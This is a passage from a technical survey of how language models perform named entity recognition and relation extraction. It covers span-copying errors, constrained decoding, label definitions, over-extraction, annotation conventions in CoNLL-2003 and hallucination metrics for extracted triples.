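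Numbering works better if the model has trained with it and doesn't have to work out the numbers itself. Raman, Naim and colleagues (2022), in *Transforming Sequence Tagging Into A Seq2Seq Task*, fine-tuned mT5, an older encoder-decoder model, on 14 formats. In their own format, a numbered marker stands before every input word, and the model writes only the markers and the tags. For "Add Kent James to the Disney soundtrack", the output starts with marker 0 and the tag O, then marker 1 and ARTIST, then marker 2 and I-ARTIST. The model copies no words, and it doesn't have to count because each marker is a single token that it can see in the input.

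When Raman and colleagues trained the base-sized model only on English and tested it on other languages, the ordinary tagging format led to added, missing or altered words in 57.4% of examples. The markers reduced this to 0.02% and raised the share of non-English sentences labelled perfectly from 31% to 47%. When the training data covered all the languages, even ordinary tagging had such errors in only 6.1% of examples, so unfamiliar text caused much of the problem. Most of the altered words were also harmless. In a closely related format that puts a tag before every copied word, 40.6% of examples in the English-only setting had a copying error somewhere, but only 4.4% had one inside a correctly tagged span.

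On the English datasets, mT5 labelled 71.9% of sentences perfectly when it output tags alone, compared with 76.2% when it output markers and tags. Without markers, the model has to count words to keep track of which one it is tagging.

### Repeated spans

Even an exact quote can be ambiguous if the same words appear more than once in the text. Raman and colleagues give the example "who plays harry potter in the harry potter movies", where the first "harry potter" is a character and the second is part of the name of a film series. If the model returns "harry potter" as a character, we can't tell from the quote which occurrence it labeled.

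This matters for highlighting the mentions or connecting them to other entities, but not for listing the people in a document. Obeidat and colleagues point out that output consisting only of strings can lose repeated mentions, which harms relation extraction.

One remedy is to ask the model for an occurrence number with each quote, such as 2 for the second "harry potter". On the pattern task, where repeats are common by design, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 48.5 to 86.5. It made no difference on entity recognition, where most names occur once in a short text. Occurrence numbers can also lower scores, because they bring back the counting problem. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, adding them to LogitMatch lowered its entity recognition score from 84.1 to 77.6. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned models also scored lower on nested entities with occurrence numbers (80.07) than with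 a plain grouped list (81.69).

The master's thesis *Information Extraction for Low-Resource Schemas* (Xu, 2026) uses a coarser number. The prompt presents the text as a list of sentences, and the model gives each quote with the numbers of the sentences it comes from. A program then searches only those sentences. This is probably easier for the model than counting occurrences across a long document, but it doesn't help with the Harry Potter question, where both mentions are in the same sentence. Xu did not test the effect of the sentence numbers on their own.

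### Restricting the model to real spans

A developer can also prevent miscopying while the model is writing. *Distillation of encoder-decoder transformers for sequence labelling* (2023) points out that any of the usual output formats can be kept free of invented text if a program restricts which tokens the model may choose at each step. Semin and colleagues' LogitMatch does this for quotes, using the raw scores ("logits") behind the model's token probabilities to rule out tokens that would not continue a stretch of the input.

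It switches between three modes. With the sentence about the mayor of "Saint - Gaudens", they work as follows:

1. **Default mode.** The model writes freely and produces the opening of the JSON record, up to the quotation mark after the field name "text".
2. **Select mode.** The next token has to be one that occurs in the input. "Saint" is available, and so are "mayor" and "Thursday". "Paris" is not, because the sentence doesn't contain it. Suppose the model picks "Saint".
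3. **Copy mode.** The model may only continue with the text that follows in the input or close the quotation. After "Saint" comes a space and then a hyphen, so the model can't write "Saint-Gaudens" even if it prefers that spelling. It writes the space, the hyphen, another space and "Gaudens", and then closes the quotation.

The closing quotation mark returns the model to default mode, where it writes the label and starts the next record. The real program also has to handle tokens that combine a quotation mark with the first letters of a word, and inputs that arrive split into different tokens than the model would use.

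As a result, every quote is a real, continuous stretch of the input, though it may be the wrong one. "Thursday" labelled as a location would pass, and so would "Saint" alone. LogitMatch also doesn't establish which occurrence of a repeated span a quote refers to, so it needs the occurrence number as much as ordinary quoting does. On the pattern task, Llama-3.3-70B scored 47.4 without the number and 86.3 with it.

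The effect on accuracy is mixed. On grammatical errors, where a model has to quote text that it tends to correct, LogitMatch raised Qwen3-8B's score from 12.1 to 17.4 and Mistral-Small-24B's from 15.5 to 23.0, though tagging still did better with both. On entity recognition, Gemma-4-31B scored 89.8 with LogitMatch and occurrence numbers, slightly above its 88.9 with tagging. But Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81.7 with ordinary quoting to 79.8, a larger drop than chance would explain, since scores on this task typically varied by less than half a point between runs.

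Semin and colleagues don't explain the drop. One possibility is that LogitMatch blocks the hyphen when a model is about to write "Saint-Gaudens", and the model closes the quotation too early. Another is that LogitMatch turns some invented spans into real but wrong ones. A model that has started on a name that isn't in the text has to finish with something from the input. That mistake is harder to notice than an invented name, which a program discards with ordinary quoting.

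LogitMatch also needs access to the model's raw scores, so Semin and colleagues could not use it with GPT-5-mini. They tried to build a version for tagging, which would have forced the model to copy the whole text exactly, but gave up because of problems with tokens that span the boundary between text and tag.

### Checking quotes against the source

Any developer can use a simpler repair, because the program already has to search the text for each quote, and a failed search shows that the quote isn't there. The program can then search again, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters, which would recover "Saint-Gaudens". If that fails too, it can drop the quote or ask the model for another. This repair works with every model and takes almost no extra work, but like LogitMatch, it can't distinguish a right span from a wrong one.

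Some programs go further and accept any passage that is similar enough. This matches more quotes but introduces new errors. "Type 2 diabetes" and "Type 1 diabetes" share 14 of their 15 characters, so a program that accepts 80% similarity would treat one as a copy of the other. In names, codes and doses, a single character can change the meaning, so a strict search that sends doubtful cases to a person is safer.

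Dropping quotes that fail the check can turn a correct answer with a small copying error into an omission. It can also distort an evaluation. Jarolím and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B agreed better with one of their human annotators (F1 of 56) than the two annotators agreed with each other (F1 of 48). But they could only calculate the model's score on the texts where its output was valid, and they point out that those texts may have been easier.

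## Labels that follow prior knowledge instead of the given definitions

A language model can copy every span exactly, use only allowed labels and still get the answer wrong. Label names are ordinary words whose usual meanings the model learned from its training text, and it may apply those meanings even when the user has defined the labels differently.

In one of the errors that Xie and colleagues collected, ChatGPT labelled the Chinese city Tianjin in a news item as a location, as most people would. But the dataset, OntoNotes, has a separate type for cities, states and countries ("geo-political entity") and uses "location" for other places, such as rivers and mountains. The prompt listed the type names without explaining the difference.

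Datasets define even a type as plain as "person" differently, so the label name isn't enough to work out what counts as one. *GoLLIE* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) points out that ACE05 counts pronouns as persons and CoNLL-2003 does not. In one of the datasets used in *GPT-NER* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), "The bodies of six people" is labelled as a person.

### "Permian" and "Super 12"

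Zhan and colleagues attribute some errors of their fine-tuned LLaMA to a conflict between the model's prior knowledge and the labelling rules. For example, the model labelled "Permian" as a location in a report on Permian cash prices. The CoNLL-2003 guidelines classify forms derived from names as miscellaneous, so "Serbia" is a location but "Serbian" is miscellaneous, and the annotators treated "Permian" as a derived form. Zhan and colleagues think the model associated the word with a region, and that this association outweighed the rule.

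"Permian" is an adjective in geology, but in the energy trade it is also short for the Permian Basin, an oil and gas region in Texas and New Mexico. If the reporter meant the region, "Permian" in "Permian prices" is a place name, like "London" in "London prices", and the rule on derived forms doesn't obviously apply.

The annotators left "Super 12", a rugby competition, unlabelled, and the model labelled it miscellaneous. Zhan and colleagues blame the breadth of that type, since a model can fit almost any name into it. But in this case the model's prior knowledge agrees with the definition, unlike the annotators' choice.

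The totals don't support the explanation either. LLaMA had far more pre-training than the encoder BERT-MRC, yet their estimated rates of wrong types were almost the same. If knowledge from pre-training were the main cause, one would expect clearly more of these errors from LLaMA.

### Replacing the label names with letters

Zhan and colleagues also ran an experiment that tests the role of label names more directly. They replaced the four names with the letters A to D, so that a training answer looked like this:

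```
<B>Havel</B> praises <D>Czech</D> native <B>Albright</B> as friend.
```

In one version, the instructions explained what each letter stood for. In the other, the models had to learn the meanings from the training sentences alone. The researchers fine-tuned all eight models on both versions, using both the original CoNLL-2003 and a corrected edition, *CleanCoNLL* (Rücker and Akbik, 2023).

The letters made almost no difference. On CoNLL-2003, average F1 changed by −0.17 points with explanations and +0.01 without them. On CleanCoNLL, the changes were −0.04 and +0.02. So a model trained on 14,000 labelled sentences doesn't need a meaningful name or a written explanation. Sainz and colleagues found much the same on the datasets their models had trained on, where average F1 was 73.0 with guidelines in the prompt and 73.3 without.

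However, the experiment only removes a model's prior knowledge of the word "location", not its knowledge of Permian. A model trained on letters could therefore make the same mistake by writing C, the letter for locations, but Zhan and colleagues don't report whether any did. Prior knowledge about entities also doesn't always determine a model's output. According to *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study of language models as annotators, question-answering systems have sometimes answered from memory when the text contradicted it, but larger language models generally follow the text.

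A prompted model, by contrast, has no training sentences from the dataset, so it has to get the meaning of a label from the name, a definition or a few examples. When Zhan and colleagues gave their eight models the usual names and five examples, all eight scored far below their fine-tuned versions. The name therefore probably matters a great deal for prompted models, and users need to know whether a written definition can override it.

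### Training models to use definitions

GoLLIE was an attempt to make models follow definitions of labels they had not seen before. Sainz and colleagues fine-tuned Code-LLaMA, a language model for programming, on 12 extraction datasets, mostly news and biomedical text. The prompt presents each label as a Python class, with the definition as its documentation and some typical spans in a comment. The model writes its answer as code too. Shortened, one of their examples looks like this:

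```
class Metric(Entity):
    """Refers to evaluation metrics ... like F1-score."""
    span: str  # Such as: "mean squared error", "DCG"

text = "Here , accuracy is measured by error rate ..."
result = [Metric(span="accuracy"), Metric(span="error rate")]
```

A model could do well in this training by recognizing each dataset and ignoring the definitions. To prevent that, the researchers kept changing the prompt. They shuffled the classes, deleted some of them along with their answers, reworded the definitions, varied the typical spans, and replaced class names with placeholders such as "LABEL 1".

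On datasets outside the training set, the version with 7 billion parameters reached an average F1 of 55.3. The same model trained without guidelines reached 42.3. Sainz and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

| Version of GoLLIE | Average zero-shot F1 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 55.3 |
| Without shuffling | 55.9 |
| Without reworded definitions | 54.8 |
| Without placeholder names | 54.6 |
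| Without deleted classes | 54.0 |
| Without typical spans | 49.9 |
| Without any of these or the definitions | 42.3 |

Hiding the label names, the change that most directly targets their usual meanings, made no statistically significant difference. The typical spans mattered most. When a dataset's guidelines didn't list any, the researchers often took them from its training data, so part of GoLLIE's gain comes from seeing examples. The definitions presumably account for much of the rest, since the model still scored 49.9 without the spans.

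Sainz and colleagues argue that models can't follow guidelines without such training. They cite GPT-3.5, which scored only about 20 on texts about music and politics when another team put definitions in its prompt. But *Show Less, Instruct More* (Zamai, Zugarini and colleagues, 2024) lists scores of 66.6 and 68.5 for GPT-3.5 on the same subjects with a different prompt. The low scores probably had more to do with the other team's particular prompt than with definitions.

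Zamai and colleagues built a model, SLIMER, whose prompts use plain language instead of code. Each prompt asks for one entity type and gives a one-sentence definition, followed by guidelines on difficult cases. ChatGPT wrote the definitions and guidelines from three examples of each type. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on only 3,910 inputs and kept nearly all of the entity types used for testing out of the training data.

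On seven test sets, the definitions and guidelines raised SLIMER's average F1 from 51.3 to 54.0. On BUSTER, a set of financial documents whose entity types were new to all the models compared, they raised it from 40.4 to 45.3. The size of the second gain is uncertain because the three training runs without definitions varied widely (a standard deviation of 5.1, against 1.0 with definitions). Training on guidelines also doesn't guarantee that a model can use new ones. GoLLIE received the same definitions for BUSTER but scored 27.7, while UniversalNER scored 34.8 without any.

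The averages conceal large differences between labels:

| Label | Model | F1 without guidelines | F1 with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer (films) | GoLLIE | 0.0 | 76.4 |
| Trailer (films) | SLIMER | 23.4 | 58.6 |
| Writer (literature) | GoLLIE | 4.2 | 65.1 |
| Political party (politics) | GoLLIE | 11.2 | 34.9 |
| Scientist (science) | GoLLIE | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| Miscellaneous (AI) | GoLLIE | 1.1 | 5.2 |
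| Amenity (restaurants) | SLIMER | 33.4 | 28.2 |

Guidelines helped most with "trailer", a word with several meanings, and least where a broader label also fitted. GoLLIE kept labelling scientists as persons, although its guidelines reserved "person" for people who were not scientists. It also often labelled political parties as organizations, which Sainz and colleagues trace to its fine-tuning data, where parties were always labelled that way. The competing meaning therefore doesn't have to come from pre-training.

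A bad guideline can make labelling worse. SLIMER's guideline for "amenity" advised against labelling abstract qualities such as "ambiance", but gave "steampunk flavored" as an example of an amenity.

### Newer models and human guidelines

Prompted models have improved a lot since then, but they still don't reliably follow guidelines written for people. For *Universal NER v2* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, researchers gave GPT and Gemini models the same guidelines as the human annotators and deliberately did not tune the prompt. On parallel texts in several languages, the models marked 30–90% more entities than people did. In the English texts, people marked 682 entities and GPT marked 1,262, so at most 54% of GPT's answers could match theirs. The researchers suspect that the models were labelling general references to organizations as well as names.

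Wang (2026), in *Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets*, tested Gemma 4 with and without definitions from the dataset's guidelines in the prompt, using 214 tweets that were difficult for a fine-tuned encoder. Without examples in the prompt, the definitions raised F1 from 57.9 to 58.2. With 20 examples chosen for similarity to the tweet, they lowered it from 66.3 to 65.2, and with 40 they raised it from 67.3 to 67.7. The definitions made no meaningful difference, while adding 40 examples raised F1 by more than nine points.

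The five types in that test were person, location, organization, date and event. A short definition of "person" adds little to the name, but a definition of "trailer" shows which meaning the user wants. This may be why Wang found no benefit from definitions, while GoLLIE and SLIMER did.

Examples can also convey an unstated rule. In the location prompt of GPT-NER, which applies GPT-3 to entity recognition, one example leaves "British" unmarked in a sentence about British mutton. This example illustrates the rule on derived forms that should have applied to "Permian". Replacing random example sentences with ones that contained similar entities raised GPT-NER's F1 on CoNLL-2003 from 72.6 to 90.0.

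Some guidelines also leave out what their original readers knew. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) examined why a model scored unexpectedly low on a corpus of disease names. The model skipped diseases that share a name with a gene, such as adenomatous polyposis coli. The original annotators labelled only diseases, so they had no gene label to choose instead. The case study suggests that experts annotating the corpus today would probably label such terms as genes too.

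The wording of the prompt can change how often a model assigns wrong types, even when the model and the types stay the same. When Merdjanovska and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b on part of CoNLL-2003, wrong types made up 28.5% of the errors with one prompt and 50.2% with another. Given the F1 scores of 85.0 and 80.5, that is roughly 55 and 120 wrong types per 1,000 entities. A team with some labelled data can therefore gain a lot by testing its instructions. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a procedure for this in which a model annotates a development set, a program compares the result with the human labels, and the guidelines are revised again.

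### Why models label too much

Prior knowledge can also lead a model to label text that should have no label. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3 to mark the locations in "Rare Hendrix song sells for $17", and it marked "Hendrix". The sentence contains no location, so the correct answer was to copy it unchanged. Xie and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may guess entities from general knowledge in such cases.

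The examples in a prompt can add to the problem if nearly all of them contain entities. In the Nepali test, at most a quarter of the examples could be tweets without entities, but at least 35% of the tweets in the training data had none, so the prompts made entities look more common than they were. Examples without entities have a drawback too, because they don't show how to mark an entity. When Wang and colleagues used only a few examples and none contained an organization, GPT-3 used its own notation instead of the required markers.

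The usual training format has a similar bias. *Rethinking Negative Instances for Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "John explored Tokyo, sampling its famed sushi, and flew back to New York." If the target answer is a list of entities, it contains only the three names. An encoder that tags each word is trained on 16 labels, counting punctuation, and 12 of them are O, for "outside" an entity. The list trains the decoder to stop after "New York", but it gives no separate signal that "sushi" is not an entity.

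**Self-verification.** GPT-NER tries to remove wrong labels by having the model check its own answers. After the model marks "Hendrix" as a location, it is asked in a second prompt whether "Hendrix" is a location in that sentence, and GPT-NER drops the label if the model answers "no". With examples in the second prompt, this raised F1 on CoNLL-2003 from 89.97 to 90.91. The gains on the other four datasets were between 0.4 and 0.6 points.

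These small gains are hard to interpret. On CoNLL-2003, precision rose and recall went from 91.40 to 92.06, but a step that only deletes entities cannot raise recall, so something else must have changed between the two measurements. On the Nepali test, precision rose and recall fell from 71.7 to 70.2, as one would expect from deleting entities. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and F1 changed by 0.03.

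This is to be expected, since the same model answers both questions. Verification can catch a slip like "Hendrix", but a model that applies the wrong definition of a location will probably apply it again when checking. Verification makes the most sense when false entries do more harm than missing ones.

**Training on text without labels.** Ding and colleagues changed the training instead. They trained Flan-T5-large, a model with both an encoder and a decoder, to write more and more of the text around the entities, and tested it on types of text that it had not trained on:

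| What the model learns to write | Omissions | Wrong types | Boundary errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities only | 7.8 | 16.7 | 3.8 | 59.0 |
| Entities and adjacent words | 7.6 | 15.7 | 3.8 | 60.3 |
| Whole sentence, entities labelled | 7.7 | 14.9 | 3.7 | 61.0 |
| Whole sentence, every word tagged | 7.5 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 61.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the model assigning fewer wrong types. Ding and colleagues think it learned to rely on context, for example that "flew to" comes before a place, instead of memorizing that New York is a place. When they put ambiguous names such as Jordan, Amazon and Mercury after "flew to", the model labelled them correctly every time. So this training seems to make the model rely less on prior knowledge about entities. Its effect on over-extraction is less clear, because the researchers didn't count that error separately.

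Their full system, GNER, reached an average F1 of 66.1 on seven test sets with LLaMA-7B. UniversalNER, which used the same base model and training data, reached 53.4. But the training data they shared included nearly all of the test types. When Zamai and colleagues applied the GNER method to LLaMA-2 and their own smaller set of types, it scored 48.2, below SLIMER's 54.0.

Writing out the whole sentence doesn't remove over-extraction entirely, since Zhan and colleagues' LLaMA did so too and still over-extracted more often than BERT-MRC.

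Another option is to train on questions whose correct answer is empty. Ding and colleagues wrote prompts that also listed types that did not occur in the sentence. Zamai and colleagues paired every passage that contained the requested type with one that did not. Neither team measured the separate effect of these questions.

### Mistakes and conventions in the annotation

All of these error counts are accurate only if the annotators were right. Rücker and Akbik checked the CoNLL-2003 labels, partly by linking the entities to Wikipedia pages. They changed 7.0% of all labels and 9.4% of those in the test set. The annotators had, for example, labelled the bookmaker William Hill as a person. On the original data, 47% of a leading model's apparent errors were correct answers. On the corrected data, this share fell to 6%, and the best models reached an F1 of 97.1.

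The corrections are also biased, because after the Wikipedia step the researchers mostly checked labels that a trained tagger disagreed with. They would have missed mistakes that the tagger shared with the annotators. In *CoNLL#*, Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024) re-examined the test set and the earlier corrections and published another corrected version, which suggests that the correct labels were still not settled.

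CleanCoNLL labels named sports leagues as miscellaneous more consistently than the original dataset, and by that rule LLaMA's answer on "Super 12" was right. Missing annotations may also explain many other over-extractions. Rücker and Akbik added about 18 entities per 1,000, including some with corrected boundaries, and LLaMA over-extracted an estimated 19 per 1,000. These rates are similar, but the added entities may not be the ones LLaMA over-extracted.

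The label for "Permian", by contrast, depends on a convention. Rücker and Akbik first derived labels from the Wikipedia links, which made "Serbian" a location because it linked to Serbia. They then restored the original rule that such adjectives are miscellaneous, which reduced the share of labels they had changed from 14.9% to 7.0%. This one rule therefore determines about 8% of the labels, more than all the corrections combined. A prompted model that applies the everyday meaning of "location" can lose a lot of F1 on these adjectives even if it understands every sentence.

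Correcting the data doesn't remove such conventions. The corrected dataset CleanCoNLL labels airports as organizations, so "Atlanta" is an organization in "the flight to Atlanta". Correction doesn't close the gap between prompted and fine-tuned models either. Even on CleanCoNLL, Zhan and colleagues' models performed far worse with five examples in the prompt than their fine-tuned versions did.

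## Relation extraction and the answer "no relation"

A relation triple is correct only if both spans, the label and the order of the entities are correct. Suppose a model always gets the order right, and gets each of the other three parts right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, only 73% of its triples will be correct.

In one test, GPT-4 had much more trouble finding the right entity pairs than choosing the relation between them. *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested it zero-shot on CoNLL04, a set of news sentences. When the prompt gave the two entities and GPT-4 only had to choose the relation, it reached an F1 of 82.1. When it had to write complete triples, it scored 26.5, or 34.8 with credit for near-miss spans. Of the 554 errors in its triples, 53% were missing spans, 34% were spans that the annotators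 had not marked, 3% were wrong labels and 0.4% were labels from outside the set.

### Ten related pairs out of 380

A text with 20 entities contains 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, of which perhaps ten are related. *Relation as a Prior* (Pi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures for real documents, with averages of 19.5 entities and 12.5 triples per document in the training set of DocRED, a dataset of Wikipedia passages. A revised version, Re-DocRED, has 28 to 35 triples per document because the original annotators missed many.

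An encoder such as GLiNER-Relex, a version of GLiNER for relations, scores pairs of entities, so "no relation" is a low score. A decoder writes triples without scoring each pair. If ten of 380 pairs are related, it has to write ten triples and then stop, and the output doesn't show whether it rejected the other 370 pairs or overlooked them.

A developer can also ask a decoder about one pair at a time, with "no relation" as one of the possible answers. This gives an explicit answer for each pair, but even a low error rate can greatly reduce precision. Suppose the model finds all ten relations but wrongly assigns a label to 5% of the 370 unrelated pairs. The roughly 18 false relations lower precision to about 35%. To reach 90% precision, the model can produce at most one false relation in the whole document.

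### False relations

Prompted models make this mistake far more often than 5% of the time. *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* (2022) reports that GPT-3 rarely answered "none" on DDI, a dataset of drug interactions, although most pairs are unrelated. In *GPT-RE*, Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) called the problem "overpredicting". They found that including unrelated pairs in the test lowered GPT-3's scores on SemEval-2010, a general dataset, and lowered them more on SciERC, a set of abstracts from AI papers in which 90% of pairs are unrelated.

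Wan and colleagues addressed this by choosing better examples for the prompt. The usual method picks training sentences that resemble the test sentence, but two similar sentences can contain very different entity pairs. They instead compared the pairs using PURE, an encoder fine-tuned for relation extraction. PURE puts markers around the two entities and combines the vectors of the opening markers into one vector for the pair. For each test pair, the system retrieved the training pairs with the most similar vectors and put them in the prompt with their labels. The scores in the table are F1 scores.

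| Examples in the prompt | SemEval | TACRED | SciERC | ACE05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.0 | 32.5 | 17.9 | 9.0 |
| Similar sentences | 79.9 | 33.5 | 21.0 | 6.3 |
| Similar sentences, with the pair named | 81.0 | 37.4 | 26.5 | 8.7 |
| Similar pairs, found by PURE | 91.9 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 68.7 |
| None (PURE alone, without GPT-3) | 89.9 | 69.7 | 68.5 | 70.1 |
| *Share of unrelated pairs* | *17.4%* | *79.4%* | *90.2%* | *95.6%* |

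With examples retrieved by PURE, GPT-3 scored within three points of PURE on every dataset. PURE learned from all the unrelated pairs in the training data, so it probably retrieves mostly unrelated pairs when the test pair is unrelated. GPT-3 may then mostly repeat their label. Wan and colleagues also had GPT-3 write an explanation of each example's label, including why an unrelated pair fits none of the categories. The explanations added about two points with examples from similar sentences, but less than one with PURE's examples. Even the best version recognized fewer unrelated pairs than fine-tuned models did.

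Wan and colleagues blame the definition of "no relation". The label means "none of the relations on this list", and many pairs with this label are connected in some other way. In the biomedical sentence "Detection of circulating DNA has been investigated for identifying various forms of cancer," GPT-5 labelled DNA as "associated with" cancer. The two are obviously connected, but the annotators saw no relation from their list.

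*Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model assigns a relation to unrelated entity pairs. On SciERC, Qwen2.5-14B did so for 1,430 of 1,475 pairs, or 96.9%. Including unrelated pairs in the test lowered its precision on the actual relations from 38.5% to 16.2%, while recall hardly changed. Many of the false relations received one vague label, "evaluate for", whose false positives rose from 248 to 851.

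A larger model made fewer of these errors, but with instructions alone it still gave a relation to most unrelated pairs:

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 96.9% | 86.9% |
| Examples in the prompt | 68.9% | 33.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8% | 10.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.4% | 10.6% |
| DEPTH | 12.6% | 5.5% |

Yang and colleagues built DEPTH, a system that first uses a grammar parser to find the shortest chain of words connecting the two entities, such as "methodology", "improve" and "accuracy". A language model then shortens the sentence to "This paper proposes a new methodology to improve accuracy" and labels the relation between the pair. The model was trained with reinforcement learning on examples of good and bad answers. A last step reviews all the labels in the sentence together. Without the parser, the 14B version's hallucination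 rate rose from 12.6% to 21.9%.

Encoders also make this error. On the same data, Yang and colleagues measured rates of 6.2% for TriMF and 22.5% for PL-Marker. A model that always answers "no relation" would score a perfect 0% on this measure. DEPTH didn't do this, since its F1 was also the highest on seven of the eight datasets. But its average rate of 7.9% would produce about 29 false relations in a text with 370 unrelated pairs, or three for every true one. Pairs from distant sentences may be easier to reject, so the real number could be lower.

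In *ANCHOR-RE*, Ming, Han and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in GPT-5. Direct prompting scored 0.769 on DDI, where 83% of pairs are unrelated. The score counts "no relation" as an ordinary label, so always answering "no relation" would have scored about 0.83.

Examples of related and unrelated pairs raised GPT-5's score to 0.841, and a second check raised it to 0.881. To build the check, Ming and colleagues ran GPT-5 on training data, collected the false relations it produced and had it turn them into rules. One rule rejects a relation if the only evidence for it is that both entities appear in a sentence with a suitable verb.

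The check had much less effect on SemRepGS, another biomedical dataset. It raised precision from 0.553 to 0.575 but lowered recall from 0.858 to 0.815, so F1 hardly changed. On ChemProt, where the test left out unrelated pairs, GPT-5 scored 0.937 with direct prompting alone. This suggests that it can choose between relations quite well when every pair has one. *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026) similarly found that wrong labels were the least frequent error of language models on academic articles.

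Pi and colleagues separated the decision of whether two entities are related from the decision of how they are related. They fine-tuned a decoder to make only the first decision, and sent the pairs that got a "yes" to the next step. On DocRED, their full system scored about two F1 points higher than the best earlier decoder method, which scored 46. Encoders based on BERT scored 61 or more.

Some extracted relations are correct but count as false because the annotations omit them. Sun (2026), in *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, had GPT-5.2 review its own triples on DocRED and delete doubtful ones. Of the deleted triples, 14% were true according to the original annotations and 31% according to the revised ones. The review raised F1 by 2.7 points on the original annotations but lowered it by 1.7 on the revised ones, so a developer who tuned a system on the original data would have adopted a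 harmful step.

Fine-tuning can also push a model too far towards "no relation". *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (2025) tested fine-tuned models on data from other sources. Given "My name is Ruben and I am from Holland", models trained on two of the datasets found no relation between Ruben and Holland. In another case, a sentence described a resident of Bridgehampton who died in San Francisco. A model gave "place of death" as the relation between Bridgehampton and San Francisco, when it held between the man and San Francisco.

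### Which entity comes first

Han and colleagues tested whether GPT models distinguish the head entity from the tail entity. They took pairs with a one-way relation, such as Steve Jobs and San Francisco in a sentence about Jobs's birth, and swapped the head and tail. Since San Francisco was not born in Steve Jobs, the answer should change to "no relation". The table gives the share of answers that changed to "no relation".

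| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL04 | 28.1% | 84.8% |
| NYT-multi | 12.6% | 46.0% |
| SemEval-2010 | 18.0% | 49.1% |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 but still failed about half the time on two datasets. Not all of these failures show confusion about direction, because prompted models tend to avoid the answer that was correct here. A fairer test would include inverse relations such as "parent of" and "child of", where the swap should change one label into the other.

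However, inverse labels also cause errors. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) examined 50 errors by small models on DocRED, including cases where a model wrote that one place contains another when the first is part of the second.

Large models can also extract a relation in one direction and leave out the other. If Ann is Bob's spouse, then Bob is Ann's spouse, and a complete DocRED answer includes both triples. Sun wrote ten rules of this kind, most of them about inverse relations. The rules applied to GPT-5.2's triples 347 times, and the implied triple was missing in 314 of those cases (90%).

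A program can add the missing triples without another call to the model. The added triples were about as precise as GPT-5.2's own when scored against the revised annotations, but only about 70% as precise when scored against the original ones, because the annotators, like the model, had often recorded only one direction.

### Labels and names from outside the input

A decoder can also write a relation that the schema doesn't contain or an entity that the text doesn't mention. *Text2KGBench* (Mihindukulasooriya, Tiwari and colleagues, 2023) defines measures of both errors that don't require annotated answers. Its schema is an ontology, a list of the kinds of things in a subject area and the relations that can hold between them.

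- **Ontology conformance** is the share of triples whose relation is in the ontology.
- **Relation hallucination** is the remaining share, or 1 minus conformance.
- **Subject hallucination** is the share of triples whose head entity occurs neither in the text nor among the ontology's concepts. The comparison ignores word endings, so "American" matches "America".
- **Object hallucination** is the same for the tail entity.

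Suppose the text is "Turing was born in London and studied at Cambridge", the ontology allows "born in" and "studied at", and a model returns five triples:

| Triple | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| (Turing, born in, London) | passes |
| (Turing, attended, Cambridge) | relation hallucination |
| (Alan Turing, studied at, Cambridge) | subject hallucination |
| (Turing, studied at, Princeton) | object hallucination |
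| (London, born in, Turing) | passes |

Four of the five relations are in the ontology, so conformance is 80% and relation hallucination is 20%. Subject and object hallucination are also 20% each. But the third triple is right except for a first name that isn't in the text, and the fifth is nonsense that passes every check. A good score therefore doesn't mean the triples are correct. On the benchmark's two datasets, the chat model Vicuna-13B had conformance of 83% and 93% but F1 scores of only 0.35 and 0.30.

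Invented relation labels are often close to allowed ones. Vicuna generated "directed" where the ontology had "director". In *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 generated "shoot" instead of "kill". Mapping such near-synonyms to the right label afterwards is much easier than repairing a false relation.

**Triples from annual reports.** Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, applied these measures to the annual reports of Volvo and Elekta, a medical technology company. They split the text into chunks of five sentences and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick extract triples from each. They wrote the first ontology by hand from the Volvo report. For the second, Gemini read each report chunk by chunk and added entity types and relations wherever the existing ones didn't suffice.

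| Report | Model | Ontology | Conformance | Invented subjects | Invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | Gemini | by hand | 100% | 1.6% | 0.24% |
| Volvo | Llama | by hand | 92.7% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Elekta | Gemini | by hand | 100% | 1.9% | 0.34% |
| Elekta | Llama | by hand | 89.4% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Volvo | Gemini | from the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Volvo | Llama | from the report | 100% | 1.2% | 0.54% |
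| Elekta | Gemini | from the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Elekta | Llama | from the report | 100% | 1.5% | 0.28% |

With the handwritten ontology, Llama invented the relation label in 7.3% of its triples on the Volvo report and 10.6% on the Elekta report, while Gemini never did. With the ontologies taken from the reports, Llama didn't invent any labels either. Wesslund and colleagues think this is because these ontologies were much smaller and had fewer overlapping labels.

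However, each report then has its own ontology, so Volvo's and Elekta's may label the same fact differently. Comparing companies requires a shared schema. The measures also leave out recall, so a model that extracted only the easiest facts would score very well.

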